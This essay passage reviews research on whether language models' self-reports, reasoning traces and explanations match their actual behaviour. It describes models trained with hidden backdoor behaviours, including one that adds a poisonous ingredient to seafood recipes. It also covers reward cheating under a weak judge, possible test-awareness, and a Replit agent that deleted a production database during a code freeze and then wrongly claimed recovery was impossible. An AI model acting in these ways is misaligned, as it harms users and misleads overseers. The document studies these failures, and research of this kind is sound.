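In an invented example, a model predicts that it would refuse 95% of requests for fake medical certificates. A researcher writes 20 such requests and sends each one ten times. The model refuses in 140 of the 200 runs, or 70%, which is 25 percentage points below its prediction. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model that refused 95% of the time would refuse in about 190 of 200 runs, and very rarely in fewer than 180.

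The gap still doesn't prove that the self-description was false. Several other things could produce it:

- The requests may not fit the claim. Perhaps the model always refuses 14 of them and never refuses the other six, which ask for a certificate as a film prop. The result then depends on six requests that the model may not have had in mind.
- The scoring may be wrong. Someone has to decide whether a reply that declines to help but includes a blank template counts as a refusal.
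- The conditions may differ. The developer may have updated the model between the question and the test, or the test may have used different background instructions.
- The model may judge well but put the wrong number on it. It might correctly rank the requests it is most likely to refuse and still overstate every percentage.
- The model may have recognised a test. If it behaves better when tested, it refuses less than 70% of the time in ordinary use, and the true gap is larger than 25 points. If it helps more readily because it takes an artificial request to be harmless, the true gap is smaller.

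A match between a model's prediction and its conduct doesn't prove self-knowledge. A model could correctly predict that it will refuse a certain kind of request 95% of the time just because most chatbots refuse such requests. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) deliberately counts any match as a success, whether it comes from internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave. This standard is sensible for a user who only wants an accurate prediction. Even by this standard, current models have a lot of room to improve. In one example, two models predicted that an edit to a prompt would not change their final answer, but the answer changed from 623 to 622.

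### Models mostly describe AI assistants in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) applied a similar procedure to nine tests of behaviour, including tests for bias, cheating, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. They tested six smaller models, and three leading ones with and without extended reasoning.

In one test, a model answers exam questions and a user then disputes its correct answers. The researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject, and asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the observed rates, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated.

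Each model also answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's answers about itself draw on information specific to that model, they should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents do. The table gives the average correlations between the answers and the tested model's behaviour.

| What the model was shown | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
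|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the test questions improved the predictions, but asking about "you" did not. The best predictor was the average behaviour of the other models, at +0.53, which doesn't require asking the model anything. When Llama-3.3-70B predicted from a description how often it would give in to pushback, it answered 0% for every subject.

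A lack of differences between models explains only part of this failure. Nearly the same exam subjects were hard for every model, which left almost no individual differences to know about. But in the tests of whether an agent follows a company's rules, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model.

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A user who wants to know how often a model might misbehave would therefore do better to ask it about AI agents in general.

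The leading models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', although the data can't rule out a small improvement. Some leading models almost never misbehaved in the tests with agents. Blandfort and Pawar can't tell whether those models are generally well behaved or behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

The models that Binder and colleagues trained predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, but only for features of a single reply. A rate describes behaviour across many conversations, so no single run of the model contains it. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

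### Personality questionnaires

Many studies of AI "personality" don't check models' descriptions of themselves against their conduct. Psychologists at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz gave questionnaires to seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, up to ten times each, and compared their answers with those of 70 people. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, the models described themselves fairly consistently, and as more conscientious, cooperative and emotionally stable than the people did. In another part of the study, ten people and six chatbots guessed whether a person or an AI system had written various texts. The people were right 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%. The study, published in *Scientific Reports*, measured how stable the models' answers were and whether readers could recognise the source of a text, but not whether the models behaved as they described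 themselves.

Gregory Serapio-García, who develops personality tests for chatbots, warns that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable on a questionnaire and then behave aggressively in a task (St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*).

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, measured conduct as well as self-description. They gave 12 models a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-control, then set them tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the models chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

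Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, the figure was 82%.

This evidence against self-descriptions is weaker than it looks, because it depends on traits meaning the same thing in models as in people. Agreeable people may tend to give way to others, but a model that calls itself agreeable might only mean that it is polite. A second experiment is less open to this objection. When Han and colleagues told models to act as an agreeable character, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently.

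Some evidence points the other way. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of three models in which agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation and the other traits had limited effects.

### Better questions, asked in a separate conversation

Broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, so *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, asked 11 models about their intentions in the task itself, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do, with an average correlation of +0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The Big Five traits predicted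 almost nothing.

The models' self-descriptions predicted their behaviour much less well when the task took place in a new conversation. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from +0.47 to −0.07. The models still described themselves in much the same way but behaved differently. Evidently, being able to see their earlier questionnaire answers had influenced their behaviour. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

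The relationship was stronger for honesty, at +0.53 in separate conversations. The researchers measured honesty by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether that confidence stayed the same on review. For implicit bias, the relationship was stable but reversed. The more strongly models said they intended to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped their word associations were. The researchers excluded this task from the +0.40 average because they expected stated intentions not to predict behavior there, as often happens with people. Including it lowered the average to +0.25.

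The problem may be that researchers borrowed these questions from human psychology. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. He gave them to 25 models 30 times each and found five consistent traits. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits.

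The models' self-descriptions correlated only .09 on average with the human ratings. Three AI judges agreed with the human raters much better (.51), so the models did differ in ways that could be detected. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, at .40, but with only 25 models that estimate is very uncertain. Self-described verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

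Contreras's study also shows that consistent self-descriptions can be misleading. The models gave nearly the same answers each time they took the questionnaire, which passed the usual checks of reliability. On one trait, a broad kind of helpfulness, the self-descriptions agreed fairly well with the AI judges (.53), but not with the people who rated the same models (.18). A developer who checked self-descriptions only against AI judges could wrongly conclude that they were accurate.

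Science News' *Are AI chatbot ‘personalities’ in the eye of the beholder?* reports on another study, in which 500 people each talked with one of 500 chatbots and then rated its personality. Their ratings often conflicted with the chatbot's ratings of itself. But human ratings are impressions of behaviour, which can also be wrong, so finding out how often a model refuses requests, for example, still requires counting refusals.

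### Stated values and actual choices

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people express when asked, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with their decisions in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) makes a similar comparison using 14,784 actions that express different values across a range of cultures and social topics. The six models' stated values matched their actions poorly, and the size of the mismatch varied with the value, culture and topic.

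In both cases, the model responds to a written scenario and nothing happens as a result. A model that says it would report a colleague's fraud has not reported anyone, though its answer is closer to conduct than a questionnaire response is.

The form of the question also affects how large the gap appears. Many studies make models choose between two options, so a model with no preference still has to pick one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that letting models give a neutral answer when they state their values makes those values match their later choices substantially better. But when the scenarios also allow neutral answers, many models keep answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between stated values and choices falls to about zero or below. Some of the reported gap therefore comes from the method, which is why the check has to vary the wording.

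*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct by having 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they choose. When offered a shorter or longer version of a task, the models chose the shorter one more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. They also preferred well-written questions and questions from people in distress. Comparing these choices with what the same models say they like would directly test their self-descriptions.

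### Models that can describe a habit they were trained to have

The best evidence that models can accurately describe some of their own conduct comes from Betley and colleagues' *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a habit without training them to describe it, and the models could then describe it.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments with open models. They trained one model to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. They trained another to write insecure code. Others learned a game in which they had to get someone to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying it themselves. The researchers then asked the models questions like "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

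The model trained to take risks described its habit correctly in all of its answers. The share of correct answers was 82% for insecure code, 72% for "ring" and 68% for "spring". Many of the questions asked for one word or a number, so the model often had to choose between two obvious options rather than describe a habit from scratch.

The mechanism may be simple, since Bozoukov and colleagues produced almost the same answers by adding one fixed pattern of activity to a model. A pattern that pushes a model towards risk might make it both choose risky bets and say "risk" when asked about itself, without examining its choices. The patterns for risk and insecure code were unrelated, and swapping them produced correct self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time, so the models had apparently not developed a general ability to describe themselves. Still, their answers about these habits were accurate,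 and a user might not care how the models arrived at them.

These results are compatible with the failures elsewhere because researchers had given these models one strong habit that showed in nearly every relevant situation. Blandfort and Pawar asked about ordinary tendencies that vary between situations and are much harder to sum up in a word.

Models also struggle to describe habits that appear only in rare circumstances. Kutsyk and Zieliński (*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, 2026) trained models with seven hidden behaviours. One model slipped a poisonous ingredient into recipes, but only when someone asked for fish or seafood. When asked what is unusual about its replies, a model like this tends to make standard claims about being helpful and harmless.

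An existing method adds a small trained component that makes a model report such habits. It worked well for some of the seven behaviours, but where it failed completely, more than 95% of the reports described a behaviour the model didn't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a separate component for each model, using the data that had taught the model its habit. Their version detected all seven behaviours and reported about half as many that the model didn't have. This version could help a company audit a model before release, but ordinary users don't have the training data it requires.

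### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in getting a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report honestly on what it has just done. After the model answers, it is asked for a separate report, called a confession. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether the answer followed each one, and anything that was unclear.

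During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the main answer. The model therefore loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its first sentence "(12)", but the sentence has 11 words in the version OpenAI published. The model wrote in its confession that the answer had not met the requirement.

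Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 10% if it broke them in 44% of cases, and 40% if it broke them in 11%. The 4.4% also excludes false alarms, in which a model confesses although it followed its instructions.

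OpenAI says almost all the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't notice its mistake. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to cheat on its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI says this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince the judge.

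A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* agrees that honesty is probably easiest for models today but doubts that this will last. As models get better at predicting which false statements they can get away with, "this is fine" may become the easiest confession to give, and checking that claim could be as hard as checking the original answer. OpenAI calls its work on confessions a proof of concept.

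Confessions are more accurate than answers to personality questionnaires, partly because the task is easier. The model can reread its answer and compare it with the instructions, much as an outside reader could. It doesn't have to predict its behaviour in a new situation or know what caused its answer, which is the knowledge measured by tests of single explanations.

### Checking an agent's account against the record

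AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also have to report on their own actions. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version would not work.

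LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces posts by Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Lemkin wrote on 18 July that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then added, "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database and called this "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he also said the company had backups, which customers could restore with one click.

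The two men's statements therefore confirm the deletion and contradict the agent's claim about recovery. How Lemkin recovered the data remains unclear. Fortune says he did it manually, but his own post credits the rollback. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes a description of the rollback feature as covering database changes, but the passage refers to the "development environment", and the agent had deleted production data.

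It is also unclear why the agent was wrong. Lemkin suspected that it had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, but the posts don't show what information it had when it replied. A full log of its actions might, and Masad promised an investigation. Lemkin got his data back without knowing the reason, by trying the rollback even though the agent had told him it was impossible.

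## What readers conclude about how the system works

Lemkin could test the agent's claim by trying the rollback, but someone reading a reasoning trace usually has no such test and must infer from the text how the model got its answer. Readers tend to conclude that the model noticed one fact, used it to calculate another and so reached its answer. That explanation can be wrong even if every sentence in the trace is true.

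### Finding the sentence that mattered

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a trace influenced a later one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote the traces for 15 primary-school maths problems, all of which both models solved.

To find the real influences, the researchers chose a sentence in a trace, deleted an earlier sentence and had the model write the chosen sentence again. They used settings that make a model's output repeatable, so only the deletion could explain a change. Another AI model then rated how similar the old and new sentences' meanings were. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the meanings clearly differed and as no influence if they were nearly the same. They left out borderline cases.

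They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 80 people, all with a degree and English as their first language. Each question showed the trace up to the chosen sentence and offered four earlier sentences as options, only one of which would change the chosen sentence if deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the changed sentence would begin. The best scorers earned a bonus.

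Participants answered an average of 29% of the 50 questions correctly. Guessing would have given them 25%. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a technical background did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

They did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that something about the wrong sentences led people to choose them. But each model had only about 25 questions, so the difference between the models may come from the particular questions.

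Pooling the answers helped a little. The most popular answer was right on 40% of the questions. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, and these majorities were also right 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Levy and colleagues call this consensus "a shared illusion", which is a little harsh because 40% is clearly better than guessing, though the majority was still wrong more often than right.

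### James's sprints

Levy and colleagues illustrate the test with a simple problem. James runs three sprints, three times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres. How far does he run in a week? The model's trace includes these four sentences, here partly paraphrased:

- **A:** a remark that James is doing sprints
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
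- **D:** a suggestion to start by understanding the parts of the problem

The trace then gives the number of sprints James does, and the next sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Which of the four sentences, if it were missing, would lead the model to instead write something that begins "So first, maybe I should find"?

The answer is C, although B is the natural choice because it contains the 60 metres. The model can still find the distance in the problem itself, which is probably why it doesn't need B. Without C, it starts to plan its approach instead of listing the facts.

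In another question, a man is buying 16 glasses, and every second glass is discounted. DeepSeek-R1 calculates a total of $64 and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" This check depended on the first words of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model would have stated the total next. Most participants thought the check depended on the step that calculated the discounted price.

People did better when one sentence plainly set up the next. For example, most saw that "16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on a sentence proposing to calculate 25% of 16.

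Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes a habit that might explain these answers. People make sense of each other's behaviour by attributing intentions, and they read a system's explanations in the same way. If a system highlights certain words, for example, readers assume it picked them as evidence for its answer. Likewise, someone who reads "Wait, is that right?" will look for something in the calculation that could have raised a doubt.

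### Is the missing sentence a reason?

If someone asked why the model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres, most people would say that the figure was in the problem. A participant who chose B may have understood where the model got its facts and still answered incorrectly, because the question was what would happen if a sentence were missing. Readers usually have a different question in mind when they ask for a reason.

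Deleting a sentence can also make no difference even when the model needs the information in it. In a problem about sheep, the model writes that if Seattle has 20, Charleston has 4 times 20. Most participants chose an earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The model needed that fact, but the trace repeats it just before the calculation, so deleting the first mention had no effect. The correct choice was the sentence saying that Seattle has 20 sheep. The removal test for important words can also miss information that is repeated.

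Sometimes the model seems to restore what the researchers deleted. In a problem about an interrupted download, they removed a sentence in which the model proposed to break the problem into parts. The next sentence the model wrote began, "Let me break it down step by step." This counts as a change because the original next sentence asked whether the download would lose its progress, though the model might have asked the same question a few sentences later.

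The test also measures only direct influence, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge. When they deleted a sentence, they kept everything the model had written after it. If an early sentence had led the model to take a certain approach, the later sentences would still reflect that approach, so the test could find that the early sentence had no influence.

Deleting any of the three wrong options left the model's next sentence essentially the same, which partly rules out the possibility that almost any deletion would change it. But the researchers ran each version only once under the repeatable settings, so the deletion that did change the sentence may only have switched the model from one continuation to another that was almost equally likely.

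Levy and colleagues conclude that these models use language "under vastly different rules than humans". Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't try the test on reasoning written by people. Readers might be just as bad at guessing what a student would have written next without "okay, let's see". The results do support the narrower conclusion that people can't reliably tell by reading a trace which sentences influenced what followed. This matters to anyone who reads traces to find out where a model's reasoning went wrong.

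### Would harder problems give a different result?

Levy and colleagues chose easy arithmetic so that participants could follow it. They also used only the first 20 or so sentences of each trace, where a model is often still restating the problem and planning how to begin. Both choices make it more likely that the influential sentence will be a stock phrase. In a long proof or a medical diagnosis, the influential sentences might contain more of the actual reasoning. The researchers expect similar results in other subjects but haven't tested this. They also couldn't test models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose raw traces are not public.

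In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied harder problems and measured a step's importance differently. They had a model continue its trace 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. They counted the step as important if the model reached its original answer much more often when it started after the step.

While solving a competition geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check its work. The first time, it wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, and this step had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that it might have put point A in the wrong place. This was correct, and the step raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. The two steps read almost identically, so a reader would have had little reason to think the second mattered more.

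This measure can disagree with deletion. A step may be logically necessary but add nothing to the model's chance of reaching its answer, because the model would have worked out that step anyway. Du and colleagues found that important steps were less common on easy problems, including the set that Levy and colleagues used. On the hardest competition problems, nearly every response had at least one important step. When a model can solve a problem easily, its individual sentences probably affect how it reaches the answer more than which answer it reaches.

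Du and colleagues asked AI models, rather than people, to find the important steps from the text. The best of the four models scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allowed. Models trained for the task did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer, perhaps because mistakes are easier to spot, but poorly on traces that ended in a right one. Human readers may therefore be struggling because the text contains little information about which steps matter.

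People agree only weakly about which step of an AI system's solution led to its answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats and asked which step led most directly to the answer. The researchers measured agreement because they thought it would be hard to define which step was correct. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats.

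Adding structure didn't solve this. One format applied a general template to each problem. For that format, 64% of responses identified a point where the reasoning changed direction, more than for any other format, and readers agreed least about the key step. The study divided 50 people among different problems, so these figures are rough.

### Much more confidence, barely more accuracy

A reader who misjudges the steps in an explanation might still learn enough from it to predict what the model will do next. Before chatbots became common, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this with other kinds of AI explanation, measuring whether users could predict a system's behaviour better after seeing explanations than before. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026) argue in *Do LLM Self-Explanations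 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that the 2024 study tested predictions only with explanations, never without them, so it couldn't measure how much the explanations helped.

Hong and Roth showed 28 student volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The students predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they did the task again, this time also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

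One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model answered no and explained that the statuettes differ from bowling pins in shape and weight. The follow-up question was whether the statuettes could replace the pins if someone modified them to the standard size, shape and weight. Participants had to predict the model's answer, even if they thought it would be wrong.

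With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident", and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The table shows results for seven ways of producing the follow-up questions.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
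| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Changes an underlying assumption | 36% | 40% |

Simulatability rose by 0.020 out of a possible 0.386, a normalized gain of about 5%, while confidence rose by about 65% of the distance to the top of its scale. This comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things. But after reading the explanations, participants rated themselves above "confident" on average and were still wrong more than a third of the time.

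The explanations may not account for all of the extra confidence. Participants first made their predictions without explanations, so seeing the same questions again may have made them more confident. The instructions also encouraged them to quote the explanation when they justified their predictions. A comparison group that saw the questions twice without an explanation would have helped separate these effects.

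The gain in accuracy, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, may be due to chance. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their study was too small to measure small effects well.

Their abstract is more favourable, reporting that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". People's accuracy rose for five kinds of follow-up question, stayed the same for one and fell for another. The results section's description, "modest and uneven improvements", fits the human data better.

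### Why the AI predictors seemed to gain more

Hong and Roth also had two AI models make predictions. On average, explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger GPT-4.1 by about 15. These gains are not directly comparable to the much smaller human one, because the AI models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no.

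Some of the AI predictors' gain in accuracy therefore came from guessing more often. For example, when GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that changed an assumption, it guessed 64% of the time without a reasoning trace and 88% of the time with one. Its overall accuracy rose from 53% to 72%, but its accuracy on the questions it guessed on fell from 83% to 81%.

That slip doesn't mean the traces misled it, because the extra questions it attempted were probably harder. But if it had tossed a coin whenever it made no guess, its accuracy would have risen from about 71% to 78%, a gain of about 7 points instead of 19. This is still more than people gained on the same kind of question, though the AI models predicted answers to a larger set of questions.

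The human gain of 5% also can't be compared directly with the 11% to 37% that Mayne and colleagues found, because they studied newer models, used different questions and relied entirely on AI observers. The smaller human gain could mean that people get less out of explanations than AI models do, that GPT-4's explanations were less useful, or that the answers to the follow-up questions were harder to predict from the explanations. To find out, researchers would have to give people and AI models the same questions and make both choose an answer.

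AI observers may also be poor substitutes for people. When Hong and Roth compared AI and human predictions on the same yes-or-no questions, the two matched only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match half the time.

### When an explanation helps and when it distracts

Participants also wrote down why they made each prediction. Hong and Roth chose a few of these comments to illustrate their results, so the comments suggest how explanations can influence readers, but not how often they do.

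Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one participant read an explanation that mentioned US programmes providing free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and inferred from it what GPT-4 would say about whether students are guaranteed lunch at school. This strategy works only if the model applies the same criterion again, so it would have failed on GPT-5.2's explanation of the vehicle dilemma.

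Explanations added little when the follow-up question was almost the same as the original, because participants could usually get it right by assuming the model would give the same answer. Participants struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't discussed. For a question about whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, the explanation relied on the phrase "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed the conditions, and one participant wrote that they weren't sure what the model would think now.

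Some explanations made participants' predictions worse. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison didn't determine GPT-4's answer, though the inference sounds reasonable. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

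## Do explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

Most people read an explanation to decide whether to accept the model's answer, not to predict its answer to a related question. They might do this well even if they can't tell which sentences of a trace influenced the model, for example by spotting an arithmetic mistake. An explanation helps if it widens the gap between how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If it raises both rates equally, it only makes readers more trusting.

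### Real, empty and bogus explanations

According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021, before chatbots became common, that explanations made people agree with an AI system's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

Explanations may have this effect even without any content. Researchers call an explanation that conveys no information "placebic", after the placebo in drug trials. The evidence on these is mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites one study in which they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. When researchers compared placebic explanations of chess puzzles with useful ones, people did significantly better on tests after the useful ones.

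Explanations can also mislead by what they leave out. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), researchers asked 41 experts whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. Some misleading explanations persuaded experts to trust a model they found untrustworthy when they could see how it worked. Their trust seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

Bogus explanations don't always persuade people. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. The participants then saw predictions from a supposed AI system, which was right half the time, and could change their guesses. Half of them also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

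Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the system's prediction at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. This is weak evidence that bogus explanations lower agreement, although it has been read as showing that they do. When the system disagreed with them, people in both groups switched an average of 8% of the time, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. Most people kept all their guesses, perhaps because they had already committed to them. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the system supposedly had no information about, and no participants remarked on it.

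In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from AI assistants. Some suggestions came with an honest attempt at an explanation, some with a deliberately made-up one, and some with none. People's trust did not differ significantly across the three when they rated suggestions one at a time. When they ranked suggestions side by side, they trusted the made-up explanations less than the honest ones.

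Chatbot users normally see one explanation at a time, so the first result is probably closer to everyday use. But a headline has no correct answer, so the study can't show whether people trusted the wrong suggestions. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the honest explanations reflected the model's real reasoning, which they acknowledge may not be true. For factual claims, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports that such systems can amplify belief in misinformation.

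### Exam problems that readers can't solve

Palod and colleagues chose difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, because a reader who can work out the answer doesn't need the explanation. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems.

Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

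- **Answer only:** the problem and R1's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the answer with R1's full trace.
- **Summary:** the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided justification:** the answer with an argument for it by DeepSeek V3, a different model. The researchers told V3 to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.
- **Arguments for and against:** the answer with V3's reasons why it might be right and why it might be wrong.

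The main measure was *false trust*, the percentage of the answers accepted by a reader that were wrong. A reader who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
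| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In the table, people who saw a trace accepted many more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. That doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces, like one-sided justifications, are "persuasive but not informative" because they lead people to accept answers whether or not they are correct.

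The claim fits one-sided justifications better, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the increase was 13.6 percentage points for right answers and only 3.8 for wrong ones, so the justifications seem to have helped even these readers somewhat in telling the two apart.

False trust was highest when participants saw only the answer, although the paper also says that traces and justifications significantly increased it by comparison. The researchers acknowledge the answer-only result in a footnote and suggest that participants didn't know enough to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it means that the explanations helped participants judge the answers.

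People who saw arguments for and against an answer had the lowest false trust and accepted the fewest wrong answers. Summaries also improved both measures, by smaller amounts, although the paper claims that only the arguments did. The arguments weren't clearly better than the traces. People who saw either one judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer.

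All these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so its standard error is roughly 5 percentage points, or about 7 for the difference between two conditions. The increase in right answers accepted with a trace is about two standard errors. The drop in wrong answers accepted with arguments for and against is only about one, so it could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made several judgments. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these figures.

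The best explanation may also depend on what the reader knows. When participants said they might solve the problem with more time, they judged best with arguments for and against (64.0% correct). When they said they couldn't solve it, they did slightly better with traces (58.9%) than with arguments for and against (56.7%). When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did best with no explanation (80.0%). These comparisons rest on even fewer judgments, so they are only suggestive.

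### Feeling that you understand

After judging each answer, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications but only 56.5% of the real traces, even though V3 had written the justifications afterwards and had played no part in producing the answers.

R1's traces may not have been faithful, but R1 wrote them while working out its answers. V3's justification could match R1's method only if the two models happened to solve the problem the same way.

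Readers probably preferred the justifications because they were easier to read. In a trace that Palod and colleagues print for a problem about an integral, the model checks the same rule twice, works through the calculation, and then notes how to format its answer. The justification gives a short, orderly derivation. A student who wants to learn how to solve the problem would reasonably prefer it, but the question was about how the AI had solved it.

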